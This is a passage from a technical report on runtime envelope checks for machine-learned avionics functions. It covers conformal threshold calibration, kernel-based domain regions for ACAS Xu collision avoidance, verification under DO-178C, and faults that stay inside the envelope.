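A regular grid achieves these minimums, but recorded flights do not form a grid. With five inputs, 3,125 randomly placed samples leave at least 37 percent of the cube uncovered, and reducing that to 1 percent takes more than 14,000. If the distance is Euclidean, each sample covers a ball instead of a cube, and the minimum rises to about 19,000 samples for five inputs and 3.9 billion for ten. The sufficient number also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, *d*. According to a standard result in *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), (2*D*/*r*)^*d* balls of radius *r* are enough to cover a region of diameter *D*.

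Knuth and colleagues trained the quadrotor's network on 9 million samples and used another million to estimate the slope. The prediction error depends on twelve variables, the six states and the six controls, so a grid of 9 million points would have fewer than four values per variable. Their guarantee was tight despite the sparse data because the error changed slowly, by about 0.2 per unit of distance, and because they collected the data close to hover.

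Real flights also occupy only a small part of the cube. This reduces the data a distance check needs even if that part is curved, whereas a hull needs less data only if the inputs lie in a flat, lower-dimensional space. If ten inputs follow a single curve through all ten dimensions, a chain of balls along the curve covers it, and doubling the curve's length only doubles the number of samples. The data requirement for a distance check therefore depends on how many ways the flight condition can vary independently, which may be three or four even when the component has ten inputs.

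### Setting the radius from held-out data

Few developers will have a slope bound they trust, so most will choose the radius by how many false alarms it causes. Conformal calibration does this with a guarantee that needs no assumption about the shape of the data. The developers set aside *N* records, compute the distance from each to the training data, and sort the distances. For a false-rejection budget ε, the radius is the *m*-th smallest distance, where

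*m* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 999 held-out records and a budget of 1 percent, *m* is 990, so nine of the held-out records lie beyond the radius.

The proof uses the same exchangeability argument as the proof for per-input bounds. A new record's distance is equally likely to take any of the *N* + 1 places in the sorted list. It exceeds the radius only if it takes one of the last *N* + 1 − *m* places, which has a probability of at most ε. Since *m* cannot be larger than *N*, the method needs at least 1/ε − 1 held-out records, which is 9 for an ε of 10 percent, 99 for 1 percent and 999 for 0.1 percent.

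Christensen and colleagues tested this kind of threshold on three synthetic regions, using a method described below. The threshold rejected 0.6 to 1.1 percent of good points with a budget of 1 percent, 4.9 to 5.2 percent with a budget of 5 percent, and 9.9 to 10.4 percent with a budget of 10 percent.

As with per-input bounds, the calibration should treat each flight as a unit. The developers compute the largest distance on each held-out flight and apply the formula to those maxima. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) does this for robots, and limits the probability of a false alarm at any point during a successful run. Limiting false alarms to 1 percent of flights takes 99 held-out flights. Per-input bounds set at the extremes of the data would need 1,999 flights to guarantee the same for ten inputs, because a flight could violate any of twenty limits. Developers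 could reduce that number by widening all twenty limits by one calibrated margin. With only twelve calibration flights, the number that Torens and colleagues flew, the lowest limit developers can guarantee is false alarms on 1/13 of flights, or 7.7 percent.

The guarantee is an average over all conditions. If 5 percent of samples come from high altitude and all the false rejections happen there, a 1 percent budget allows the check to reject one high-altitude sample in five. *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* addresses a similar problem with error bars by calibrating them separately for each range of predicted values. With separate calibration, each group needs its own 1/ε − 1 held-out cases.

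Conformal calibration limits the false-alarm rate but not how many unfamiliar inputs the check accepts. A check that never raised an alarm would satisfy any limit on false alarms. The problem is worse when training data are sparse, because the held-out records are also far from the training points and calibration produces a large radius. As the data become sparser, the check accepts inputs that resemble them less, even though the false-alarm rate stays on target.

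*Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) says that such thresholds do not guarantee detection. It combines a nearest-neighbour distance with two other anomaly scores, and the threshold for each may reject up to 5 percent of good inputs. One of its filters accepts an input only if it passes all three thresholds, so that filter can reject up to 15 percent of good inputs. To keep the total at 5 percent, the developers would have to divide the 5 percent among the three scores.

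Limiting missed alarms requires examples of inputs that should trigger an alarm. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses recordings of both safe trajectories and ones that became unsafe. It scores a predicted state by comparing its distance to the nearest unsafe point with its distance to the nearest safe one. It then sets the threshold so that the warning comes too late, or not at all, in at most a chosen share of unsafe trajectories. An envelope check usually has no such examples, because it is meant to detect conditions that nobody recorded. Where examples exist, the guarantee covers only future cases that resemble them.

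If a slope bound is available, the developers can compare the two radii. Suppose the error limit permits a radius of at most 0.1, but a 1 percent rejection budget requires at least 0.2. With a radius of 0.2, the earlier example allows an error of 1.3° instead of 0.8°. With 0.1, the check rejects more inputs than the budget allows. More training data would reduce the radius that the budget requires, and a network with smaller errors would increase the radius that the error limit permits.

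### A kernel method for collision avoidance

A fixed radius treats dense and sparse parts of the data alike. The kernel method of Christensen and colleagues adapts to the local spacing. It gives every stored state *x*ᵢ a bell-shaped zone, in which the affinity falls from 1 at the state itself towards 0 far away:

*a*ᵢ(*x*) = exp(−½ Σⱼ (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢⱼ)² / *w*ᵢⱼ)

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the squared width of the zone for input *j*. The total affinity combines all *N* zones:

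*A*(*x*) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − *a*ᵢ(*x*))

Two states that each contribute 0.5 give a total of 0.75. The check accepts the input if *A*(*x*) is at least a threshold ζ.

The widths come from the data. Let *g*ᵢⱼ be the difference in input *j* between state *i* and its nearest neighbour, and let *g* be the median distance between a state and its nearest neighbour. Then

*w*ᵢⱼ = (κ − λ) exp(−*g*ᵢⱼ/*g*) + λ, with κ = *g*² ln *N* and λ = e⁻¹⁰κ

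With 622,110 states, a zone in a crowded area can be up to 3.65 median gaps wide, enough to merge with its neighbours. If the nearest neighbour is five median gaps away in one input, the zone's width in that input shrinks to 0.3 median gaps. An isolated record therefore adds very little to the accepted region, which limits the damage if that record is corrupted.

Conformal calibration on held-out data sets the threshold, with the affinity in place of the distance. For a budget of 10 percent, the threshold was 0.9923 for VCAS and 0.9861 for HCAS. Thresholds so close to 1 cause a numerical problem. When the team computed the product directly for VCAS, the affinity rounded to exactly 1 for 26.3 percent of test points, which made them impossible to rank. The software therefore adds up the logarithms ln(1 − *a*ᵢ(*x*)) and compares the sum with ln(1 − ζ).

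Developers can also supply points that the region must exclude. The algorithm finds the excluded point with the highest affinity and the zone that contributes most to it, narrows that zone by a fixed factor, and repeats until every excluded point is below a chosen limit. Christensen and colleagues prove that the algorithm always terminates. To exclude close vertical encounters from VCAS, they used 20,000 stored states and 62,192 excluded points. The algorithm took 4,389 steps, narrowed only 235 zones, and brought every excluded point below 0.01. This region wrongly accepted only 0.55 percent of new points in the earlier comparison with the hull. In synthetic tests, narrowing the zones made the check reject at most 5 percent of the good points it had previously accepted. The algorithm controls the affinity only at the listed points, so an unsafe area without listed points can remain inside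 the region.

For the main test, the team built regions from 622,110 recorded VCAS states and 385,925 HCAS states, then compared them with the known design domains on a million test points for each system.

| | VCAS | HCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Test points inside the known domain | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Precision (share of accepted points inside the domain), any threshold | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Recall (share of the domain's points accepted), loosest threshold | 0.633 | 0.655 |
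| Recall, threshold for a 10 percent budget | 0.592 | 0.461 |

Both known domains are boxes, so ordinary per-input bounds would have almost perfect precision and recall if the recorded states reached both ends of every range. They would get those scores by accepting large areas that no recorded state had visited, which an envelope check should reject. Low recall is therefore not a fault here, and high precision shows only that the region stays inside the box. The experiment with the excluded encounters is better evidence because it tests whether the region stays out of a gap inside the data.

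A plain distance check may do nearly as well as the kernel method. On five synthetic regions with 1,000 stored points each, Christensen and colleagues ranked test points by affinity and by nearest-neighbour distance with *k* = 5. The two methods' scores differed by at most 0.002 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The kernel method's main practical advantage is then how it handles excluded points. A distance check could handle them similarly by comparing the distances to the nearest good and bad points, as the flight-test monitor does.

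Christensen and colleagues state that they have not tested the method on data that differ between development and operation, or on mislabelled records. They also report that with five inputs and sparse data, the region depends strongly on the width of the zones. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the method accepted 86 percent of the points outside the true region, so calibration is essential. Because the zones line up with the input axes, they fit tilted data less well. With 1,000 stored points, the overlap with a narrow band was 0.916 when the band ran along an axis and 0.744 when it was steeply tilted. Flight parameters such as airspeed and angle of attack often form tilted bands.

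### The memory the stored data take up

Besides search time, the main resource these checks need is memory, since the aircraft has to carry the training data. For each state, the kernel method stores two numbers per input, its value and the width of its zone. In the researchers' implementation, 600,000 states with five inputs take up 48 megabytes, at 8 bytes per number. The same calculation gives the sizes for VCAS, where four inputs vary, and HCAS, which has seven. A plain distance check in single precision needs only one 4-byte number per input for each state.

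| | VCAS | HCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel method, all states | 39.8 MB | 43.2 MB |
| Plain distance check, all states | 10.0 MB | 10.8 MB |
| Neural networks | 0.103 MB | 0.442 MB |
| Lookup table that the networks replace | 1,220 MB | 40.6 MB |

The last two rows are from Julian and Kochenderfer, whose networks belong to the same family but cover somewhat different input ranges. The kernel check for VCAS is almost 400 times as large as the networks it would guard. For HCAS, it is larger than the lookup table. An aircraft with enough memory for such a check could carry that table instead and would not need the networks, although a table that also covered a range of speeds would be bigger.

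Storing fewer states reduces the memory needed. Christensen and colleagues drew two random sets of 5,000 VCAS states, less than 1 percent of the total, and got almost the same scores as with all of them. Precision was 0.998 for both sets, and recall was 0.633 for one and 0.634 for the other. With 5,000 states, the kernel method needs 0.32 megabytes, about three times as much as the networks, and a plain distance check needs 0.08 megabytes, slightly less than the networks.

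The stability offers limited reassurance because the team measured it at the loosest threshold, where even distant states can be enough for acceptance. Regions with similar totals can also accept different points. With four inputs, keeping one state in 124 makes the typical gap between stored states about 3.3 times as wide. A distance check then needs a radius larger by the same factor to avoid extra false alarms, and the part of the error bound that depends on distance grows equally.

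## Verifying the check and what a proof of it buys

An envelope check can take a learned function out of use at any moment, so developers have to show that the check works. The check is ordinary code with a fixed table of numbers, so they can follow DO-178C, the standard that authorities accept for airborne software. DO-178C assigns software a level from A to E according to the worst effect of a failure, and Level A requires the most evidence. The developers write requirements, test the software against each one, and show that the tests exercised the code. They also have to verify and control any separate file of numbers that affects the software's behaviour, such as a list of limits or training records.

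The corresponding rules for the network are unfinished. EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on artificial intelligence on 3 June 2026, extending the earlier guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no human present. EASA took comments on it until 12 August. SAE and EUROCAE are still writing ARP6983/ED-324, their joint standard for machine learning. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE still listed it as a draft in July.

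### Requirements and tests

For per-input bounds, the check must accept *x* if *L*ⱼ ≤ *x*ⱼ ≤ *U*ⱼ for every *j* and raise an alarm otherwise. At Level A, tests must show that each comparison can change the result on its own. With five inputs, this takes eleven tests: one with every value inside its limits and, for each of the ten limits, one that violates only that limit.

Tests with full code coverage can still miss wrong limits. If the code loops through the limits, it contains only two comparisons, and three tests cover them even if most of the stored limits are wrong. Developers should therefore test every limit at its exact value and at the next representable number beyond it. For single-precision inputs, they can also test all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible bit patterns, which a desktop computer can do within minutes for each input.

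A convex hull check also has an exact requirement, because a point is in the hull exactly when it is a weighted average of the training points. If the software stores the hull's facets, the code is another short loop, and a program on the ground can generate a test point just beyond each facet.

A solver that runs in flight is much harder to test. The simplex method, the classic way to solve a linear programme, works with a small set of training records and swaps one record at a time until it finds valid weights or shows that none exist. Its code has separate paths for ties, sets of records that lie in a common plane, and calculations that have become too inaccurate to continue. Developers can test each path, but the input determines the order in which the paths run, and there are too many orders to test.

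Checking the solver's answer with a second, much smaller program removes the need to rely on the solver. The small program confirms that the solver's weights are nonnegative and add up to one, recomputes the weighted average, and accepts the input only if the average matches it. A bug in the solver can then cause a false alarm but not a wrong acceptance, so the small program needs the strictest verification. The solver must still be unable to overwrite the small program's memory or use up its computing time.

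The requirement for a distance check has to specify the scaling, the metric, *k* and the radius. An exhaustive search, which compares the input with every stored record, needs about as little code as a box check. With *k* = 1, each stored record should give a distance of zero when used as an input, and running this test checks the data as well as the code.

### Execution time and stored data

Flight software has to finish within a fixed time slot, so developers need an upper limit on its running time. Checking a box with *d* inputs takes at most 2*d* comparisons. Checking a hull with *m* stored facets takes *m* × *d* multiplications.

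The simplex method has no useful limit on its number of steps. For the angle-of-attack estimator of Lerro and colleagues, it works with eight of the 13,248 training records at a time. If it never returns to the same set of eight, it can take at most about 2 × 10²⁸ steps, the number of such sets. In practice it needs very few, but developers have to cap the number of steps and make the check raise an alarm when the solver reaches the cap. They should count these alarms during testing, because a low cap adds false alarms unrelated to the data.

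An exhaustive distance search has a firm limit on the number of multiplications per input. For the same estimator, it takes 13,248 × 7, or about 93,000. For the vertical collision-avoidance system, with all 622,110 recorded states, it takes about 2.5 million, a modest load for a function that runs once a second.

Faster searches are less simple than an exhaustive one. A k-d tree repeatedly splits the records by one input at a time, so the search can skip branches that are too far away. In the worst case it still visits every record, so the guaranteed limit is no better than for an exhaustive search. Christensen and colleagues use a k-d tree to store corrections to their collision-avoidance networks, and report mean times of 20 and 46 microseconds per input on a desktop processor. But an avionics developer would need the longest time on the aircraft's own processor.

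Approximate searches stop early and may return a record that is not the nearest. For *k* = 1, this can only add false alarms, because any stored record within the radius proves that the input belongs to the accepted region. The argument fails if the software also compresses the records, because the computed distance may then be too small. Developers should calibrate the radius with the same search that they install, or the false-alarm rate will differ from the one they measured.

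An engineer can read the fourteen limits for seven inputs and compare each with the flight-test report, but nobody can do this for 13,248 records. However, a single wrong number does more damage in the short list. One flipped bit can turn an airspeed limit of 140 m/s into 35,840 m/s, which removes that limit. In a distance check with *k* = 1, one corrupted record adds one small ball to the accepted region. A checksum detects the flipped bit in either case, but not a limit that was wrong when the developers stored it.

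### Rounding, invalid numbers and wrong units

Delseny and colleagues list the effects of floating-point arithmetic among the open concerns about putting learned functions on board. A box check avoids almost all of these effects because comparing two numbers involves no rounding. But if developers calculate the limits in double precision and store them in single, a training record exactly on a limit may fall outside it. Rounding lower limits down and upper limits up prevents this.

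The vertices of a hull lie exactly on several of its facets, so rounding alone can determine whether the software accepts them. A small margin prevents this. Solvers also work to a tolerance, often about 10⁻⁶, and may return slightly negative weights. If all 13,248 weights can be as low as −10⁻⁶, an accepted input can lie outside the hull by up to 1.3 percent of the data's width. With seven inputs, the simplex method returns at most eight nonzero weights, which makes the effect negligible, but other methods can spread the error over every weight.

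Computing a distance by subtracting and squaring is accurate enough for any reasonable radius. Some libraries use a faster formula, |*x*|² − 2*x*·*y* + |*y*|², which subtracts large numbers. For altitudes near 10,000 m, the squares are around 100 million, where neighbouring single-precision numbers are 8 apart. Differences of less than about 3 m then disappear, and the squared distance can come out negative, which makes its square root NaN.

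NaN can also arrive as an input, and the earlier warning about comparisons applies to all three checks. In a distance check, a NaN input makes every distance NaN. A loop that keeps only smaller distances never replaces its starting value, normally infinity, so the check raises the alarm. A loop that replaces the value unless the new distance is larger can end with NaN as the smallest distance, and since "NaN > *r*" is false, the check raises no alarm. Clamping can also hide the problem, because the C functions fmin and fmax return the other number when one argument is NaN, so a clamp built from them turns NaN into the lower limit. Developers should test for NaN and infinity before anything else processes the input.

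Swapped inputs are obvious if their ranges differ. If the software swaps airspeed and angle of attack in the stall-margin function, every sample fails the bounds check. In ACAS Xu, however, bearing and relative heading have identical ranges, so swapping them violates no limit. To catch that swap, a test must give each input a different value and compare the result with a known correct output.

The three checks can give different results when a unit is wrong. Suppose a new airspeed unit reports knots instead of metres per second. At a true speed of 65 m/s and an angle of attack of 10.2°, the software receives 126 and 10.2. Both values lie within their bounds, so the box check accepts them. It would catch the error only when the aircraft flew faster than 72 m/s. The hull check rejects them because α + 0.16*V* is 30.4, and the maximum in the training data is 25.3. A distance check also rejects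 them, since the closest training data are about 0.45 away in scaled units.

The table uses the angle-of-attack estimator, with seven inputs and 13,248 records, as its example.

| | Per-input bounds | Hull, stored facets | Hull, solver in flight | Distance, exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact requirement | Yes | Yes, plus a margin for rounding | Yes, but the solver applies a tolerance | Yes, once metric, *k* and radius are fixed |
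| Testing | Every limit | Every facet | Every branch, but not every sequence of steps | Short code, every record |
| Limit on running time | 14 comparisons | 7 multiplications per facet | Only with a cap on steps | About 93,000 multiplications |
| Stored data | 56 bytes | Up to 770 billion facets, probably far fewer | 370 kB | 370 kB |
| Main numerical risk | NaN | Points on the surface | Tolerance, failure to finish | Cancellation in the fast formula |

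### Proving a property of the network inside a box

The box has another advantage, because programs that verify neural networks usually take a box as their starting point. Developers can use the same limits in a proof on the ground and in the check on board. The argument is an assume-guarantee argument, in which one part of the system guarantees what the proof about another part assumes:

1. Choose a box *B* and a set *S* of acceptable outputs.
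2. Prove on the ground that the network's output *h*(*x*) lies in *S* for every *x* in *B*.
3. In flight, test whether the current input lies in *B*.
4. If it does, *h*(*x*) lies in *S*. If it does not, discard the output and use the fallback, which needs its own safety argument.

These steps don't use the training data. The proof covers every point in the box, including the regions without data, where hidden extrapolation can occur. For example, developers might prove that the stall-margin network outputs less than 4° whenever the angle of attack is above 14°. This would hold at 130 m/s and 15° even though no training flight came near that combination.

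But an output can satisfy the property and still be badly wrong. At 130 m/s and 15°, the wing may already have stalled, yet a reported margin of 3° would satisfy the property. To prove that the output is right, developers need a formula or table that gives the right answer throughout the box, and few learned functions have one.

Such a proof can fail even when the limit being checked is true. Suppose a network has two inputs, *u* and *v*, each between 0 and 1. Its two hidden units compute max(0, *u* − *v*) and max(0, *v* − *u*), and the output is their sum. A verifier that tracks only ranges finds that each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two units are never positive together. The verifier can confirm this only after it splits both input ranges at 0.5, which creates four smaller boxes where the ranges give a maximum of 1. An "unknown"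 result may therefore mean only that the boxes were too large, but each further split adds computing time, and the number of boxes multiplies with the number of inputs.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier and applied it to the ACAS Xu networks. Engineers had previously tested collision avoidance in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out a wrong advisory between the tested points. The first proofs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), by 2023 a competition for verifiers included 186 tasks covering ten properties over the 45 ACAS Xu networks, and allowed 116 seconds for each task. Many of these properties concern a small part of the domain. One applies only when the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 ft/s, close to the upper limit of 1,200.

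The argument also holds only if the check tests the values that the network actually receives and the network has not been retrained since the proof. Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but the aircraft's computer rounds, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof may fail in flight. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) avoids modeling that arithmetic by rounding each input to a fixed grid before the network receives it, then running the network on every grid value. This works for collision-avoidance networks with three inputs, but ten inputs would produce too many grid values to run.

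### Boxes on internal neuron values

A box on raw pixels excludes almost nothing, and a large image network is too big for most verifiers. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, describe a way round both problems. It places the box on the values inside the network, at a layer near the output. For each neuron *i* in that layer, with value *f*ᵢ(*x*) on picture *x*, the developers record

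*m*ᵢ = min *f*ᵢ(*x*) − δ and *M*ᵢ = max *f*ᵢ(*x*) + δ

where the minimum and maximum run over the collected data and δ is a small margin. They then prove that no combination of values within these limits can make the remaining layers produce an unsafe output. In flight, the software raises an alarm if any neuron leaves its range. The verifier never has to handle the pixels or the early layers.

The guarantee holds only for inputs that pass the run-time test, as Cheng and colleagues stress. It also covers only properties of the output, such as a limit on a steering command. If an unfamiliar picture produces ordinary neuron values, as it can, the proof shows that the output is within its permitted range, but it doesn't show that the output matches the scene.

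Neuron boxes contain empty regions for the same reason input boxes do. In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) divide the neuron values into clusters and draw a box around each. In their two-dimensional example with five points, the two cluster boxes cover only seven of the 25 grid cells in the single box. Testing a box with *n* neurons still takes only 2*n* stored numbers, but developers have to repeat any proof for each box. They also draw boxes around the values that accompanied wrong classifications. An input whose values fall in both kinds of box gets the verdict "uncertain".

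Real pictures differ slightly from those in the training set, and these differences cause false alarms when the ranges are tight. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) computes the lowest and highest value each neuron can take when a training picture, or an early layer's response to it, changes by up to a chosen amount Δ. Ranges that include these extremes provably cause no alarm on any input within Δ of a training example. On a laboratory race track, this cut the false-alarm rate from 0.62 to 0.125 percent, and the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice at about the same rate. At ten pictures a second, 0.125 percent would mean a false alarm every 80 seconds on average. Wider ranges also make the safety proof harder, because it has to cover more neuron values.

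### Collision-avoidance networks with a safety net

When a proof fails in part of the domain, the developers can use a different function there. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes this design for the 304,000 boxes of the earlier ACAS Xu example. The lookup table serves as the specification, and the system keeps the original table entries for every box in which a verifier cannot confirm that the network meets it. In flight, a check module looks up whether the input lies in one of these boxes, and the system uses the table entries if it does and the network otherwise.

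The team first ran a fast verifier, which took about 15 minutes. They then passed the undecided boxes to slower verifiers, which took another 48 to 63 hours depending on the network. Each box needs 24 bytes for its corners, so even 18,000 unconfirmed boxes would take less than half a megabyte, not counting their table entries.

This is a strong result, since it covers every point in a box and the reference comes from an accepted standard. However, it holds only for the two fixed speeds, which the team chose because they usually represent the worst case. Varying the speeds raises the number of boxes to 36.8 million, 121 times as many. At the same rate, the slower verifiers would need eight to ten months on one machine, and five-dimensional boxes are harder to verify than three-dimensional ones. Where the table has different advisories at the corners of a box, the network can give any of them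 anywhere in the box and still pass, so agreement is looser along the boundaries between advisories.

Damour and colleagues support the design with an assurance case, a structured argument of about 120 claims and pieces of evidence. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) developed the argument further in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* and warned that parts may have to change when the standard appears.

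Christensen and colleagues (2026) replaced the verifier with enumeration. They ran their networks at every grid point, about 2.2 million for horizontal avoidance (HCAS) and 36.5 million for vertical avoidance (VCAS), and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. They argue that this meets EASA's objective for a quantified limit on errors, because the combined system makes no errors at the grid points. Between grid points, the aircraft uses the advisory for the nearest one, whereas the original tables interpolate.

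| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with at least 4 GiB for a full ACAS X table, but their own grids are much smaller than that table. At one byte per grid point, a plain list of all the correct advisories would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, and would give the same output everywhere without a network. More compact storage could reduce the VCAS system to an estimated 20 MiB, but a list with half a byte per point would need only about 17 MiB. The work shows that a safety net can remove every disagreement on a grid, but not yet that combining it with a network saves memory. A full-scale system might save memory if the networks could reproduce a much larger table with few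 corrections.

The guarantee holds only within the grid, so the system still needs a range check on its inputs before any clamping.

### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the best-known quantitative argument for simple checks. It starts from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. One has about 100,000 lines of code, while the other is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults.

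With two complex channels, engineers cannot multiply the failure probabilities, because a situation that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. Littlewood and Rushby use a different quantity for the simple channel. Let *p*_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and *p*_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that at least one demand exists on which it would fail. Then

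P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

The derivation relies on these premises:

- Either channel alone can make the system safe, so the system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect.
- An imperfect B fails whenever A does. This is deliberately pessimistic.
- Once both probabilities are known, the fact that B is imperfect says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand.

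Assessors do not know the probabilities exactly, and a misunderstood requirement could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability *C* for such common causes, which gives *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*_A × *P*_B, where the capital letters stand for the assessors' estimates. With 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for the complex channel and 10⁻² for the simple one, the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Common causes contribute half of this, so improving either channel would help little.

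In an aircraft, the simple channel is often a monitor that raises an alarm when the complex one misbehaves. The rate of undetected failures is then at most *M* + *F*_A × *P*_B, where *F*_A is the complex channel's failure rate and *M* covers parts that both channels share, such as sensors. This bound supports the existing practice, suggested in aircraft guidelines, that a Level C function and a Level A monitor can together meet Level A. The pairing is attractive for learned components because developers have shown them to be compatible with conventional assurance only up to Level C, and only for selected applications.

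An envelope check does not satisfy the premise about perfection. Thorough verification can make it perfect against the requirement "raise an alarm when the input is outside the region", but the formula requires a monitor that is perfect against "raise an alarm when the output is wrong". If the network makes even one error inside the region, the check is certainly imperfect against that second requirement, so *P*_B is 1 and the formula gives no improvement.

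A more useful calculation splits the network's errors into those inside the region, at rate *F*_in, and those outside, at rate *F*_out. The rate of errors without an alarm is at most

*F*_in + *F*_out × *P*_B

where *P*_B is now the probability that the check fails its own requirement. Take a network that makes one serious error per 1,000 hours, and suppose that 90 percent of the errors occur inside a box. Even a flawless bounds check leaves 0.9 errors per 1,000 hours. Suppose a distance check leaves 60 percent inside its region but has a 1 percent probability of being imperfect. It leaves 0.604. The distance check is better by a third, even if the probability that the box check is imperfect is only one in a million. The percentages are invented, but the point holds generally. Once *P*_B is small, more verification of the check hardly matters unless *F*_in is small too.

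*Modeling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) extends the original argument to a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect". This extension does not support the envelope check either, since most errors may occur inside the region.

If the developers have used the assume-guarantee argument to prove that no input in the box can violate a property, *F*_in is zero for violations of that property, leaving only *F*_out × *P*_B. The simplicity of the box is most useful in this case. Developers who also want to exclude unfamiliar combinations can run a distance check after the box check and raise an alarm if either rejects the input. Provided the two checks are properly separated, a bug in the distance check cannot weaken the guarantee from the box.

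Making a monitor simple does not prevent false alarms caused by its requirement. As Littlewood and Rushby put it, "a perfect monitor is only as good as the properties that it monitors". In 1997, the crew of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. A monitor had treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as evidence of a faulty data bus and triggered a reset. The roll rates were real, and the monitor had done what its designers specified.

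Suppressing alarms can also be dangerous. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent monitor could warn of low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers did this to avoid false alarms. An envelope check with a 1 percent false-rejection budget will raise false alarms even if its code is perfect, so the fallback has to be safe enough to use on flights where nothing is wrong.

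## Faults that leave the input inside the envelope

An in-envelope fault is a sensor, data or model fault that produces a wrong result while the input stays inside the envelope. These faults contribute to *F*_in, the error rate that remains however thoroughly developers verify the check. Examples include a vane that reads one degree low and a network that outputs bad advice for an input in the middle of its training data.

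### Why one reading is not enough

Suppose two aircraft fly at 100 m/s. The first has working sensors and a true angle of attack of 5°. The second has a true angle of attack of 4°, but its vane reads 1° too high. The stall-margin function receives 100 m/s and 5° in both aircraft. An envelope check is a fixed rule that turns those two numbers into "accept" or "alarm", so it must give the same result for both. It therefore either misses the fault in the second aircraft or raises a false alarm in the first. More training data, a better distance metric, or a proof that the check is free of bugs cannot change this.

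Most faults produce some readings that a healthy aircraft could also produce and some that it could not. Let *P* be the distribution of readings from healthy aircraft, *Q* the distribution with the fault, and *A* the set of readings for which a test raises an alarm. Then

*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*) ≤ max_B [*Q*(*B*) − *P*(*B*)]

where the maximum runs over all sets *B* of readings. The left side is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. The right side, called the total variation distance, depends only on the fault and on how healthy aircraft fly. If healthy angles at 100 m/s are spread evenly between 3.5° and 5.6° and the vane reads 0.5° high, the distance is about 0.24. A test that never raises a false alarm can therefore catch at most about 24 percent of the faulty readings. If the aircraft holds a steady 4.3°, it catches none, because every reading is 4.8°.

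A test can do better only if it has more to go on:

- **More variables.** An accelerometer shows whether the aircraft is manoeuvring, which narrows the range of plausible angles at a given airspeed.
- **Time history.** A vane in moving air flutters slightly, so an angle that stays exactly the same for a minute is suspicious even if it is ordinary.
- **An independent source.** A second vane, or an estimate from other sensors, can contradict the first.

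An envelope check can include any of these as extra inputs. If the developers add a second vane, the healthy data lie close to the line where the two readings are equal, so a convex hull or a distance check will detect a large disagreement. Per-input bounds will not, because each vane's reading is normal by itself. Bounds also make poor use of time history. The helicopter weight estimator's check applies the same limits to all 25 successive values of a parameter, so a signal frozen within those limits passes.

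The argument then applies to the larger set of measurements. For example, two vanes that freeze at about the same angle agree with each other as two healthy vanes would.

### Kinds of in-envelope fault

The examples in the table all concern the stall-margin function.

| Fault | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible sensor bias | The vane reads 1° low | A second vane, or an estimate from other sensors |
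| Frozen or delayed signal | The vane sticks at an ordinary angle | Time history, or a second source |
| Inlier | A scaling error turns 9° at 100 m/s into 4.5° | A source that does not pass through the same software |
| Novelty | Ice lowers the stalling angle, and no input measures ice | An ice detector |
| Wrong labels | The margins in the training data are 2° too large | A second method of measuring the margin |
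| Model error where data are dense | The network fits the data badly around 100 m/s | Tests or proofs that compare outputs with correct answers |
| Fault after the check | A flipped bit changes one of the network's weights | A checksum, or a test of the output |

The largest bias that can go undetected depends on where the aircraft is in the envelope. For level flight at the reference angle, the next table compares per-input bounds with the bound on the ratio α/α_ref, which follows the data band exactly.

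| Airspeed | True angle | Bias that per-input bounds accept | Bias that the ratio bound accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m/s | 12.0° | −10.2° to +3.6° | −2.4° to +3.6° |
| 100 m/s | 4.3° | −2.6° to +11.3° | −0.9° to +1.3° |
| 140 m/s | 2.2° | −0.4° to +13.4° | −0.4° to +0.7° |

A vane that reads low is the dangerous case, because the function then overstates the distance to the stall. Both checks let through the largest errors of this kind at 60 m/s, where the aircraft is closest to stalling.

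A delay produces an error equal to the delay times the rate of change. If the angle rises by 2° per second and the signal arrives half a second late, the function uses an angle 1° too small. The error disappears in steady flight, so a test on the ground or in cruise would not show it.

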